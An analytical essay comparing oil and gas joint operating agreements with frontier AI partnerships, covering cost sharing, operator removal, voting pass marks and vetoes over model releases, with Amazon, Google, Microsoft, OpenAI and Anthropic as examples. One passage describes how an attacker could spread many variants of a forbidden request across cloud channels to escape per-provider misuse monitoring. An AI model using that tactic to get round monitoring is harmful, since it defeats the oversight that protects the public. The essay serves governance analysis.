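# Allocating safety authority and liability in frontier AI partnerships: lessons from oil and gas joint operating agreements

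## What oil operating agreements and AI partnerships are

A joint operating agreement (JOA) is a contract between companies that co-own oil or gas rights. Under it, the companies appoint one of themselves, the operator, to run the work, and they all share the costs, output and losses. The other companies, the non-operators, pay their shares of the costs and vote on the larger decisions. The Texas Supreme Court gave a similar definition in *Tawes v. Barnes* (2011), which also mentions recourse against a party that defaults. *Old Forms, New Fights*, by the law professor Ehrman, opens its survey of recent Texas disputes with the court's definition.

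Frontier AI models, too, usually depend on several companies. A developer trains the model, cloud providers supply the computing and sell access, and investors, often the same cloud companies, provide money. If a model turns out to be dangerous, the most important questions are who can halt its deployment and who bears the losses if it causes a catastrophe. Oil companies answered both long ago in standard contract clauses that courts have since interpreted. No published work appears to compare those clauses with AI deals, and no court has to treat an AI partnership like an oil venture.

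### Why companies share a field, and why by contract

Some companies share a field because they have to. In the United States, many people own the minerals under a producing area, and they may lease to different companies. A single well commonly has dozens of working-interest owners, the companies or people with a right to produce and a duty to help pay (Lowe, 2014, *Some Recurring Issues in Operating Agreements*). State well-spacing rules also push neighbouring leaseholders to pool their leases. Others share by choice. In shale, for example, companies may know that the oil is there but can often reach it only with horizontal drilling and fracturing, which few want to pay for alone (Kulander, 2022, *Fundamentals of Joint Operating Agreements*). Outside the United States and Canada, the state almost always owns the oil. Companies there usually share because of the cost of exploring in remote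 places and the political risk, according to *How Far Does the CAPL Travel* (Josephson).

The co-owners could form a corporation or a partnership instead of relying on a contract, but Lowe describes drawbacks to both. A corporation would shield its owners from its debts, but its profits would be taxed twice, and the owners might lose some use of the venture's tax losses. A partnership avoids both tax problems because profits and losses pass directly to the partners. But partners owe each other fiduciary duties (duties of loyalty that go beyond the contract), their interests are hard to sell, and "from a liability viewpoint, partnership is a disaster".

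Joint and several liability can be disastrous for a partner because a creditor can make any one partner pay the whole debt. The partner that paid must then recover the others' shares from them, and it bears the loss if they have no money. Under several liability, each party owes only its own share, and the creditor bears the risk that one of them cannot pay.

The co-owners keep their property separate and sign a contract about how to work it. The clearest public text is the *Model Form Operating Agreement* (1982) of the AAPL, the trade association of American landmen, who negotiate oil leases. Under it, each party owns a stated percentage of the equipment and of the oil and gas, and bears the same percentage of costs and liabilities. Liability is "several, not joint or collective", and the parties declare that they intend no partnership. As a result, according to Lowe, each party holds separate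 property for tax purposes, non-operators can in effect lose only what they put in, and the operator is an independent contractor that is liable for its own wrongs and contracts.

Several liability is secure between the co-owners but much less so towards governments and injured outsiders, because a contract binds only the companies that sign it. Black and Dundas explain in *Joint Operating Agreements* (1992) that companies holding a British petroleum licence owe its obligations to the state jointly and severally, whatever percentages they agree among themselves. The operator's independent-contractor label may not hold up either. Murphy warned in *Model Form International Operating Agreement* (1996) that under Texas law it would probably fail if non-operators exercised significant control over the operator's daily work.

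### The model forms

There is no single JOA. There are families of model forms, and the parties fill in blanks, strike out clauses and add their own.

The American model operating agreements began in Oklahoma in the 1950s. Until then, many operators had insisted on their own drafts, and Kulander reports that the resulting "form wars" held up projects. *An Introduction to the AAPL Model Form Operating Agreement* credits 26 oil companies with solving this problem by merging 17 company forms into one. A Tulsa publisher issued it in 1956 as Form 610. The landmen's association took it over about ten years later and revised it in 1977, 1982, 1989 and 2015. Form 610 is the usual starting point for work on land in the United States. Western Canada, the deepwater Gulf of Mexico and Australia each have their own form.

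In most of the rest of the world, parties start from the model form of the Association of International Petroleum Negotiators (AIPN), now the Association of International Energy Negotiators (AIEN). Its drafters met seventeen times over two years from 1988. According to Murphy, they aimed to cover the 75 to 80% of every operating agreement that is standard wording. For the rest, they wrote alternatives that the parties choose by marking a space. Josephson reports that some users complain that so many options slow negotiations, and replies in part that state oil companies and small private firms want different things from the same contract. The current edition dates from 16 February 2023, according to the law firm Bracewell (2023). IISTL's *Changes to the latest version of AIEN’s Model Joint Operating Agreement* describes it as the model that companies use most often worldwide, though seldom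 in Britain.

In 1977 the British government made new offshore licences depend in part on a JOA acceptable to the British National Oil Corporation, a state company that held stakes in many fields and had few staff to watch them. Black and Dundas say this is why British JOAs keep the operator under a committee of the co-owners, while American forms leave it freer. Since 1976 the government has also required companies to submit the terms of each new JOA for approval, and it can revoke the licences of companies that start work without that approval. The current form is in the *Joint Operating Agreement Pack* from OEUK, the offshore trade body, which contains a 2009 text with updates from November 2021.

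Older editions of the model form stay in use after new ones appear. Cycle Oil & Gas' *Model Form Operating Agreement* (2024), for land in two Kansas counties, uses the 1989 form. Ehrman describes a 2026 federal case in Texas, *McCully-Chapman v. Ovintiv*, about a 1977 form that the original parties signed in 1982. The operator had used it for horizontal wells, proposed in 2019 and 2021, that ran through the contract area and into neighbouring land. The form covered "any well on the Contract Area" and did not limit new drilling techniques, so it applied to these wells. Broad wording can still apply after the technology changes, but it can also bind a party that never considered the new technology. This matters for AI partnerships because a model can gain abilities from one version to the next.

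### Three partners and one model

A model's weights are the numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone with a copy of them and suitable computers can run it. Serving means running the model so that customers can use it. Training produces the weights once, but serving continues for as long as anyone sells the model, and it may take place in data centres that the developer does not own.

In an AI partnership, the developer makes the weights, a cloud provider owns the machines that serve them and often sells access under its own brand, and an investor supplies capital. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the FTC, the American competition regulator, examines the deals that Microsoft, Amazon and Google's parent Alphabet made with two developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the FTC's announcement of the report, the cloud companies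 obtained equity, revenue-sharing rights, and certain rights of consultation, control and exclusivity. A separate FTC summary of the report also lists billions of dollars in cloud commitments.

An imaginary partnership helps compare such deals with a JOA. Its partners, Developer, Cloud and Investor, hold participating interests of 60%, 25% and 15%. A participating interest is a party's percentage share of costs, output, votes and losses under a JOA. Much of the contract's clarity comes from using the same percentage for all four.

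Suppose Developer is the operator and serving the model for some period costs $100 million. Under the accounting clause of the 1982 AAPL form, Developer pays the suppliers, then charges Cloud $25 million and Investor $15 million for their shares. It bears the remaining $60 million itself. Developer can also send the others an estimate of the next month's expense and collect their shares in advance.

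Suppose Investor does not pay. After sixty days, Developer can ask the non-defaulting parties to cover the missing $15 million in proportion to their interests. Developer and Cloud together hold 85%, so Developer covers 60/85 of the gap, about $10.6 million, and Cloud covers 25/85, about $4.4 million, which raises Cloud's bill from $25 million to $29.4 million. In return, both acquire the operator's security rights over Investor's share of the equipment and output, and can try to recover the money from that share. Liability under a JOA is therefore not entirely several, because the partners cover one another's unpaid running expenses.

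Joint and several liability would be far harsher. A creditor owed the same $100 million could demand all of it from Cloud, perhaps because Cloud is the richest of the three. Cloud would then have to seek $60 million from Developer and $15 million from Investor. If Developer were bankrupt and paid nothing, Cloud would bear at least $85 million of the debt, even though its share was $25 million.

Real AI deals have no participating interests. Amazon and Google own shares in Anthropic, which give them part of the company but not part of its model. A shareholder's percentage does not fix its share of the computing bill or of a judgment against the developer. The 60, 25 and 15 percent interests are hypothetical figures used to work through the oil clauses.

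### Co-owner, contractor or lender

Before applying a JOA clause to an AI partner, one has to know which kind of party to an oil project the partner resembles. There are at least three kinds. Co-owners sign the JOA. Drilling contractors do much of the physical work for a price, and under the AAPL form the operator hires them competitively at the going rates in the area. Lenders advance money and expect repayment with interest. These parties differ in whether they share the costs, share the output, own the asset, and run the machinery.

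| Party | Shares costs | Shares output | Owns the asset | Hands on the machinery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Non-operator | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Drilling contractor | No, it charges for its work | No | No | Yes |
| Lender | No | No, it earns interest | No, though it may hold security over it | No |

The rows are the typical cases. Kulander mentions contract operators, for instance, which run a field while owning no part of it.

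Amazon's position in Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is a good case for trying the test because Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 made many of the terms public. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) puts Amazon's holding at 14.6% of the shares and Google's at 13.4%. That looks like co-ownership, but an oil company with 14.6% of a field would have 14.6% of the vote, while these shares belong to a class that carries no votes except where the law requires them. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the holders of that class as mainly "strategic business partners".

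A non-operator pays the operator a share of the project's costs, whereas Anthropic, the developer, pays Amazon, its cloud provider. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity. In this respect, Amazon is more like a contractor with an unusually good contract than a co-owner. Its shares in Anthropic can lose value if Anthropic's costs run out of control, but it is not billed for 14.6% of those costs, as a non-operator with the same stake would be.

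The comparison is more mixed for output. Amazon's cloud business sells Claude to companies through its Bedrock platform, as Fortune (2026) reported, and keeps a fee. Sales through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft made up about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Lichtenberg. An oil co-owner takes its own barrels and may sell them to anyone. A reseller's fee is closer to a commission, although Amazon's shares also give it a claim on any profit Anthropic eventually distributes. Amazon also supplies Anthropic with chips and data centres, a role closer to the drilling crew's than to the passive partner's.

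Amazon has also lent money to Anthropic. By the end of June 2026 it had put $8 billion into convertible notes, which are loans that the holder can exchange for shares, and $10 billion into non-voting preferred stock. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026) adds that a further $15 billion remained available under a financing facility. The notes can convert only while Amazon's stake is 12% or less. Converting all of them would raise that stake to 23.6%, according to the prospectus figures that Lichtenberg cites. Until a note converts, Amazon is a creditor for that money. The chip company Broadcom is also both a supplier and a creditor. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes notes from Broadcom that cover Anthropic's chip rent, with interest that compounds instead of falling due in cash.

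Amazon therefore partly fits all three descriptions, but none of them well. Anthropic describes Amazon, Google and Microsoft as partners that "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". The four answers are not linked here as they are in a JOA, where a large share of the asset brings a large share of the costs and votes. A cloud company can hold a large share of the developer's stock, own the computers and collect rent on them, yet have no vote as a shareholder. Any power it has to stop the model must then come from elsewhere, such as its service contract or its physical control of the computers.

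Parties to oil projects also sometimes hold several roles. In a case that Ehrman discusses, a lender named CL III took over a bankrupt borrower's interest in a Texas pipeline and oil property, and in 2015 signed a JOA as co-owner. The builder of the pipeline still had an unpaid claim secured on the property. CL III bought that claim and used it to foreclose on the property. Its partners sued, arguing that a co-owner that had agreed to share expenses could not do this. In January 2026 a Texas appeals court held that nothing in the JOA prevented the foreclosure, because CL III had made its promises as a co-owner and the contract did not limit its rights as a creditor. On the same reasoning, a cloud company's promises as a shareholder would not restrain it as a lender or as the owner of the data centre, unless the parties had agreed otherwise in writing.

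## Who runs the operation

A joint operating agreement (JOA) sets out how the operator is appointed, what it owes its partners and how they can remove it. AI companies divide the corresponding work differently across sales channels, so who operates a model depends partly on where the customer buys it.

### The operator's job

The co-owners name the operator in the contract, usually choosing the party with the largest interest. Under the 1982 AAPL form, the operator then has "full control of all operations" on the contract area, within the limits of the agreement. Non-operators can decline to pay for a new well, but they do not choose the drilling crew or give it orders. Some partners want more involvement in the work. The drafters of the AIPN's 2012 form debated integrated project teams, in which staff from several partners work on a defined task such as the development plan. According to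 King & Spalding's *2012 AIPN Model International Joint Operating Agreement* (2012), they decided that such teams were not standard industry practice and put sample wording in the guidance notes instead.

The operator has a duty to do the work properly as well as control over it. The 1982 edition requires work to be done "in a good and workmanlike manner", and the 1989 edition adds diligence, good oilfield practice and compliance with the law. Lawyers usually measure this against a reasonably prudent operator, meaning a competent company that takes ordinary care in the same circumstances. A prudent operator can still drill a dry hole or suffer a blowout, because the test concerns conduct, not results.

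The prudent-operator standard works in oil because a court can compare an operator's conduct with that of many others. Lowe counts nearly a million producing wells in the United States, most of them under at least one operating agreement, so a court can ask experienced drillers what a careful company would have done. Only a few companies train frontier models, and their methods change with each generation. If a contract required only that Developer be prudent, a court would have little evidence of what prudence requires. The partners would do better to list the tests and safeguards they expect in the contract.

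The operator is supposed to neither gain nor lose by doing the job. It makes its money as its partners do, from its share of the oil. In the imaginary partnership, Developer gets back exactly the $40 million it spent on behalf of Cloud and Investor. King & Spalding call this no-gain, no-loss rule the basic premise of the AIPN forms. They also report that its supporters argue that an operator who gets no extra benefit from the role should not take on extra risk either.

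That argument for treating oil operators leniently is weaker for a company that profits from operating, as Amazon does through its resale fees and computing charges. Because such a company earns more the more the model runs, it also has a financial reason to hesitate before halting operations.

Under the 1982 form, non-operators have the right to visit the site at their own cost and risk, inspect the operator's books, and request daily drilling reports, well logs and copies of whatever the operator files with government agencies. The 2012 AIPN form added wider duties for the operator to give partners information before it goes to the authorities.

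The operator normally needs its partners' approval for any single project above a dollar limit set in the form. The limit does not apply in an explosion, fire, flood or other sudden emergency, when the operator may take the steps and spend the money it thinks necessary to protect life and property. It must report to the others as promptly as possible. If Developer spent $20 million this way, Cloud would owe $5 million and Investor $3 million, although neither had agreed to it. The operator's own opinion is enough because waiting for a vote could delay the emergency response.

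A similar clause would suit AI, where a developer might suddenly need engineers and a lot of computing power to trace what a misused model had done. But the oil clause depends on a single operator to notice the emergency and tell everyone else.

### Losing the job

An operator under the 1982 form can resign at any time by written notice. It also counts as having resigned if it ceases to exist, no longer owns an interest in the contract area or can no longer do the work.

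The partners can remove the operator only for a reason, such as insolvency or a failure to carry out its duties. Removal requires the votes of at least two non-operators who together own a majority of the interests not held by the operator. In a vote to remove Developer, Cloud would hold 25 of the 40 points that count, or 62.5%, but would still need Investor's vote. The 1989 form requires "good cause", which covers gross negligence (carelessness far worse than an ordinary mistake), wilful misconduct (deliberate or knowingly reckless wrongdoing) and a material breach of the ordinary operating standard. The operator first gets written notice and thirty days to fix the problem, or forty-eight hours if the complaint concerns an operation already under way.

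Attempts to remove an operator for cause tend to become disputes about whether the cause exists. Lowe suggested that the AAPL's drafters make the removal clauses more certain and add an option to remove the operator without cause. Some North Sea contracts already had this option, and an English court ruled on it in *TAQA Bratani v RockRose* (2020).

The case concerned five blocks in the Brae fields, held under agreements from 1979, 1980 and 1990 (Lowery 2020, *Ted Lowery on a termination that was not subject to good faith*). Marathon Oil UK operated all five, and RockRose bought the company in 2019. The other co-owners (two TAQA companies, JX Nippon and Spirit Energy) voted unanimously to remove it as operator. The contracts allowed them to do so on at least ninety days' notice, according to a case summary on JD Supra, a legal news site.

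The parties disputed whether the co-owners had to use this power in good faith. English courts have sometimes read such a duty into long-term contracts that depend on close cooperation, and Norton Rose Fulbright's *Staying faithful* (2020) places the case in that line of decisions. Judge Pelling found no such duty here. The co-owners could vote in their own interests, and the court would not examine whether their decision was rational. The law firm CMS notes that similar clauses remain in a number of North Sea agreements and are an option in the 2012 AIPN form. But Bankes (2020), in *No Implied Duties When Voting to Discharge an Operator*, stresses that removing an operator can be quite difficult, depending on the terms of the JOA.

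In the imaginary partnership, Cloud and Investor would both have to agree to remove Developer under either the Brae clause or the 1982 form, but under the Brae clause they would not have to prove anything. That could matter a great deal for safety, since partners may have worrying test results long before they can prove a breach. The same power could also make a model less safe. If Developer held back a release because it was worried about the model, Cloud and Investor could replace it with a less worried company without giving a reason. An AI contract that allowed removal at will would need an exception for an operator that had delayed or halted work on safety grounds.

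Both kinds of removal are slow. At Brae the notice period was at least ninety days. Under the 1982 form, removal takes effect on the first day of the month after ninety days have passed, unless a successor takes over sooner. The outgoing operator runs the field in the meantime, so partners who fear an imminent accident need some other power.

### Four jobs and several sales channels

Operating a frontier model involves at least four jobs: training it, holding the weights, serving customers and watching for misuse. An oil operator is responsible for all the corresponding work in its field, even when it hires contractors. In AI, which company does each job depends on the channel through which customers get access to the model.

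When customers buy Claude directly from Anthropic, Anthropic does all four, though often on rented machines. On Amazon Bedrock, by contrast, Anthropic trains the model and AWS, Amazon's cloud business, runs it. According to *Data protection*, a page of AWS's technical documentation, the Bedrock team owns and operates a "Model Deployment Account" for each developer that sells through Bedrock, in every region where the service is available. After the developer delivers its model, AWS copies the software into these accounts. The developer has no access to them, so it cannot see Bedrock's logs, customers' prompts or the responses they receive.

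AWS also watches for misuse on Bedrock. It keeps all traffic to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, two of Anthropic's strongest models, for up to 30 days and scans it automatically. AWS staff may read what the scans flag, but AWS does not share this material with Anthropic. These rules come from the European cloud edition of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. Anthropic has a say in them. According to AWS's *Data retention*, some developers require human review as a condition of access to their models, and AWS blocks customers who have not permitted it. Anthropic also decides which customers may use Claude without any retention.

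Amazon's customers can avoid this arrangement and still buy through Amazon. Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS* describes a separate product in which AWS handles sign-in and billing, while Anthropic runs the service and sets the usage limits.

Google offers the same choice under the labels "Google managed" and "Anthropic managed". Under the first, Google runs the models, so it must hold a copy of the weights. According to Google Cloud, both Google and the developers of the strongest outside models use automated tools to look for abuse in the logs. Customers of Claude Fable 5 must agree to share their data with Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, however, the retained data is stored in Google's cloud, and Google Cloud tells users of partner models generally that it does not share their prompts with third parties. These statements would be consistent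 if Anthropic examined the data inside Google's cloud, but the public wording does not make clear whether it does.

On Microsoft's Foundry platform, the operator depends on which company developed the model. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, Anthropic runs Claude there, even on Microsoft's machines, and reviews the content that its safety systems flag. Microsoft's role for Claude is closer to supplying the platform. By contrast, Microsoft operates OpenAI's models, which it hosts separately from OpenAI's own services. OpenAI does not receive the prompts, and Microsoft employees review suspected abuse.

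| Sales channel | Trains the model | Holds the weights in use | Serves customers | Watches for misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own service | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Anthropic, on Amazon's machines | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Claude on Amazon Bedrock | Anthropic | AWS | AWS | AWS, partly on Anthropic's conditions |
| Claude on Google Cloud, Google managed | Anthropic | Google | Google | Google, with Anthropic for the strongest models |
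| Claude on Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic | Anthropic, on its own or Microsoft's machines | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| OpenAI models on Microsoft Foundry | OpenAI | Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft |

### One model with several operators

Claude Fable 5 is sold through all five of the Claude channels, so it has at least three operators at once: Anthropic, AWS and Google. OpenAI's models are also moving towards having several operators. In April 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft changed their agreement so that OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud provider (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI has since brought its models to Bedrock, and Google Cloud lists several GPT models among those it monitors.

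Oil companies need a single operator partly because two crews drilling into one reservoir would get in each other's way. Copies of a model do not interfere with each other, so AI partners have no physical reason to choose one operator. In practice, their customers choose the operator, whereas buyers of crude oil have no say in who operates the well. A company that sets up Claude on Foundry chooses between Anthropic's machines and Microsoft's, and a Google Cloud customer can pick who runs the service.

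Different operators can retire the same model at different times. Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)* notes that Google sets its own retirement dates for the models it serves, and that these can differ from Anthropic's. Claude Opus 4, an older model, is still on the Google-managed list but no longer on the list for Claude Platform on AWS. If Anthropic decided that an old model had become unsafe, it would need Google's cooperation, or a contractual right, to retire it on the Google-managed service.

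Misuse is also harder to spot when several companies each watch their own channel. Anthropic keeps 30 days of traffic for its strongest models because some attacks become visible only across many requests. For example, an attacker may send hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping one gets through. An attacker who spread those versions over Bedrock, Google Cloud and Anthropic's own service might look unremarkable on each. AWS does not give Anthropic the retained traffic, so Anthropic could not use it to connect the requests.

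On Bedrock, AWS resembles the operator and Anthropic the non-operator, even though Anthropic made the model. Anthropic has less information than a non-operating oil company, which can inspect the site and read the daily drilling reports, because it cannot enter the accounts or see the logs. This restriction is reasonable, since Bedrock's customers want their data kept from the developer. The unpublished contract between the two companies may require AWS to report serious incidents. If it doesn't, Anthropic could be the last to learn of them, even though it understands the model best. Partners could fix much of this without exposing customers' data by requiring every operator to promptly describe to the others any serious misuse it finds.

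### Stargate's division of roles

Stargate, announced in January 2025, came closer to the language of a JOA than any other AI partnership. It was to be a new company that would spend $500 billion over four years on data centres for OpenAI. Its first equity funders were SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and the investment company MGX. According to OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project*, SoftBank had "financial responsibility" and OpenAI had "operational responsibility", with SoftBank's Masayoshi Son as chairman.

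The resemblance is limited. Under a JOA the operator also pays a share of the costs, whereas the announcement made SoftBank responsible for finance and OpenAI for operations. It did not specify what OpenAI would owe SoftBank if it ran the operations badly, or whether SoftBank could replace it as operator. OpenAI would also be operating data centres, and running a data centre safely is a different task from deciding whether a model is safe to sell.

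The arrangement has since changed. By September 2025, SoftBank and its partners were calling Stargate "OpenAI's overarching AI infrastructure platform", with nearly 7 gigawatts of planned capacity across several sites and suppliers (SoftBank, 2025). In August 2026, OpenAI leased a 10-gigawatt campus from SB Energy, a SoftBank company (Deutscher, 2026). That campus matches the capacity originally planned for all of Stargate. It is unclear whether the joint company announced in 2025 still has any role, but a lease is a much more ordinary contract than the one the announcement seemed to promise.

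### Why a developer is hard to replace

The best-known attempt to remove the head of a frontier developer took place at OpenAI in November 2023. On 17 November, the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft, the largest investor, had no seat on that board. Within three days it had offered jobs to Altman and any staff who wanted to follow him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to accept. Altman returned as chief executive within five days of his dismissal, with a mostly new board.

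OpenAI's dismissal of Sam Altman is only indirect evidence, because a company was removing its own executive rather than partners replacing an operator. The board had about as much formal power as the Brae co-owners, but the dismissal failed because almost everything the board wanted to protect depended on people who could leave. Microsoft, an investor with no vote, had more influence on the outcome than the directors did, because its offer of jobs, backed by money and computers, made the staff's threat to leave believable.

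Replacing the operator of an oil field can be slow and unpleasant, and in Britain the regulator has to approve the new one. But the co-owners still own the oil, the wells and the equipment. Many companies know how to run a well, and the new operator can often hire the same drilling contractors.

A model's weights would also survive a change of operator. Microsoft has a licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032 and already runs those models for its own customers, so it could probably keep serving the current ones if OpenAI stopped work. Correcting a newly discovered flaw or training a successor would be harder, because it takes training code, data, test records and, above all, the people who know how they fit together. The developer has most of these, and its partners do not co-own them.

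Replacing an operator is therefore realistic for some of the four jobs and not for others. A developer unhappy with one cloud company could move its customers to another, and the work of watching for misuse would move with them. Replacing the company that trains the model would be closer to starting again. For Cloud and Investor to have a real power to remove Developer, their contract would have to let them hire Developer's staff and give its successor what it needs, including a copy of the weights, the training code and the records of safety tests. These rights would make the threat of removal more believable, but the extra copy of the weights would increase the risk of theft.

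## Votes and vetoes before a release

Removing an operator takes months, so a partner that objects to a particular project needs a say before the work begins. Under the American onshore forms, its main choice is whether to help pay for a new well. British and international agreements usually also give it a vote on a committee that approves the operator's plans. In AI, the nearest equivalent is the decision to release a new model.

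### The operating committee

Under the first AIPN form, as Murphy describes it, an operating committee governs the venture. Each company appoints one representative and an alternate, who may bring technical advisers. The operator chairs the meetings, but a non-operator can also call one with at least fifteen days' notice and an agenda. The committee can vote on a proposal missing from the agenda only if every party agrees to consider it. The representatives sign a record of each vote at the time, because companies used to argue months later about what they had decided.

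Each year the operator proposes a work programme of planned wells and surveys, and a budget to pay for it. The committee approves both on an agreed timetable. The operator can then overspend a single item by up to 10%, or the whole budget by up to 5%, without further approval. On a $100 million budget for serving the model, Developer could therefore spend $105 million. If it needed more and its partners refused, it would have to wind the work down. But if the committee cannot agree on work that the companies have promised to the government, the operator must do whatever keeps the government contract in force.

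In an oil field, a limit on spending also roughly limits risk, because more wells cost more money. The link is much weaker in AI, where a new model can have dangerous abilities that the old one lacked and cost no more to run. AI partners would need to approve the particular model, what it may do and who may use it, as well as the spending.

Some oil agreements require a second vote before the operator spends money already in the budget. Operators complain that this lets their partners reopen a settled decision. Murphy reports that non-operators short of cash sometimes reject good proposals because they want to delay paying for them. An optional provision in the AIPN form addresses this by letting a party refuse only if its refusal is "duly justified" and it gives its reasons.

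AI partners have a better case for voting twice, because they approve a year's plans before there is a model to test. They could vote first on whether to pay for the training, and again on whether to release the model once they have the test results. The rule about reasons would be useful here too, because a cloud company that sells its own models might use a safety vote to delay a competitor.

The contract should also specify how to treat a party that does not reply to a request for a vote. Oil agreements often set a deadline, after which that party is treated as having made a particular choice. The deadline is hours away if a drilling rig is standing idle at the partners' expense, and days away otherwise. Delaying a model's release can reduce sales, but AI partners are not paying for an idle rig, so they could allow more time and count a failure to reply as a vote against release.

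### Who can block a decision

The pass mark is the percentage of participating interests that must vote in favour for a decision to pass. Murphy calls it one of the most hotly contested provisions in any operating agreement. A party can block a decision alone if its share exceeds 100% minus the pass mark, because the others cannot reach the pass mark without it.

If Developer (60%), Cloud (25%) and Investor (15%) choose a pass mark of 65%, it takes more than 35% to block a decision. Developer can do that alone, while Cloud and Investor would have to combine their shares to reach 40%. At a pass mark of 80%, more than 20% is enough to block, so Cloud also has a veto. At 90%, more than 10% is enough, so all three parties have a veto.

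| Pass mark | Smallest group that can pass a decision | Who can block it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Above 40%, up to 60% | Developer | Developer |
| Above 60%, up to 75% | Developer and either partner | Developer |
| Above 75%, up to 85% | Developer and Cloud | Developer and Cloud |
| Above 85% | All three | All three |

Within each row, the exact pass mark makes no difference. Cloud would gain nothing by negotiating it up from 65% to 75%, but a pass mark of 76% would give Cloud a veto. The AIPN form also lets the parties require a minimum number of companies to vote in favour. If they required two, Developer could not pass anything alone, even at a pass mark of 55%.

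A change of ownership can create or destroy a veto even if the pass mark stays the same. If Investor sold its share to Cloud, Cloud would hold 40% and could block decisions even at a pass mark of 65%. Adding a partner can have the opposite effect. Murphy explains that when a government takes a share in an oil project, the other parties' interests shrink in proportion. If a new partner took 20% of the imaginary venture in this way, Cloud's share would fall from 25% to 20%. It would then lose its veto at a pass mark of 80%, because blocking a decision would require more than 20%. A partner that wants a lasting veto over safety should have the contract grant it one regardless of its share.

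Some matters need everyone's agreement, such as adding a late item to the committee's agenda or, normally, changing the contract itself. For AI partners, an obvious candidate is publishing a model's weights, since nobody can recall the copies afterwards. But unanimity gives the smallest partner a lot of bargaining power. Investor could refuse to approve a safe release until the others offered it more of the revenue.

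Vetoes can also keep information from the partners who need it. The AIPN form requires the operator to deliver certain reports "as instructed by the Operating Committee". Murphy points out that this works well only if the operator cannot veto the instruction. Developer, with 60% of the vote, could block a request for its own test results at any pass mark above 40%. The partners should therefore write the duty to share those results into the contract, so that it does not depend on a vote.

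Even a successful veto may not prevent the work. The AIPN form is meant to encourage exploration, so a company that loses the vote can usually carry out the project at its own expense. The veto then keeps the objectors' money out of the project, which is what most oil companies want from it. A partner worried about a dangerous model, however, wants to prevent the release itself.

### Starting and stopping

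A veto over starting work does not let its holder stop work already under way. Under the AIPN form, the operator can abandon a well if conditions in it make drilling impractical. Otherwise the operating committee has to approve stopping, so a partner that could have vetoed the well before drilling began now needs enough other partners to vote with it.

Suppose the pass mark is 80% for every decision, and Cloud votes for a release. Two months later, it sees evidence that criminals are using the model to attack hospitals. Cloud's 25% would have been enough to block the release, but ending it requires another 55 points. Developer's vote would make up the difference. At a pass mark of 90%, Cloud would also need Investor's vote, so Investor, with 15%, could keep the model running against the wishes of the other two.

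Raising the pass mark therefore makes a release harder to approve and harder to reverse. Oil companies have some reason to accept this, since abandoning a half-drilled well can waste most of the money spent on it. But a suspended model's weights remain intact, so its operator can start serving it again. AI partners could reasonably set a high pass mark for releasing a model and a much lower one for suspending it. If release required 90% of the vote and suspension 25%, any partner could prevent a release, and either Developer or Cloud alone could suspend the model.

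### Microsoft and OpenAI's joint safety board

The nearest known equivalent of an operating committee in an AI partnership is the Deployment Safety Board, which Microsoft and OpenAI set up to review models before release. Microsoft (2023) described the board in a statement dated 26 October 2023 for the British government's AI Safety Summit. The companies established its processes in 2021. They also agreed on capability thresholds that would trigger a review before a model's first release or its "downstream deployment".

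For each review, staff documented in detail how the two companies had identified, measured and managed the risks. Where appropriate, this included evaluations by outsiders and adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make the model misbehave. The board had reviewed several frontier models in this way, including GPT-4. Microsoft then separately reviewed the model as part of a finished product, with any extra safeguards.

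Microsoft's description of these reviews did not cover how the board voted or what happened if the companies disagreed. If each company had half the votes, requiring more than 50% for approval would have given each a veto. But the board may only have given advice, and a dispute over an early test of GPT-4 suggests that its approval was not always necessary in practice.

In late 2022, Microsoft was testing a chatbot in its Bing search engine with users in India. Semafor reported in early 2023 that the chatbot had called one user "irrelevant and doomed". Another user wrote on a Microsoft forum that the company should remove the bot or fix it completely. According to Futurism, such complaints had appeared by late November 2022, more than two months before the chatbot's Western launch. A Microsoft spokesperson later seemed to confirm that the company had been testing the chatbot before then.

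The accusation that Microsoft had bypassed safety checks became public in 2024, when Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance research at OpenAI, said some employees thought Microsoft had not properly tested a new version of GPT-4 before adding it to Bing. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that Microsoft denied this. In April 2026 the New Yorker published a fuller account by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, based on internal documents and more than 100 interviews. According to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, they reported that Indian users were the first members of the public to encounter GPT-4 and did not know it. They also reported that Microsoft ran the test against OpenAI's advice and without the joint board's clearance.

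The forum posts and the spokesperson's comments are good evidence that Microsoft tested a chatbot in India. The evidence that the chatbot ran on GPT-4 and that the test bypassed the board comes from the New Yorker's sources, and Microsoft had denied a similar claim in 2024. Eleven months after the Indian complaints, Microsoft nonetheless presented Bing Chat to the British government as an example of careful practice, saying it had tested the chatbot extensively with OpenAI before a limited preview.

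If the New Yorker's account is right, OpenAI's objection failed because Microsoft had the model, computers and search engine users it needed to run the test. An oil partner that votes against a well can withhold its share of the money, but Microsoft did not need OpenAI's money. A veto would have been much stronger if Microsoft had needed OpenAI's help to run the model. For instance, the companies could have kept the weights encrypted until both had supplied a key.

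### Avoiding a review

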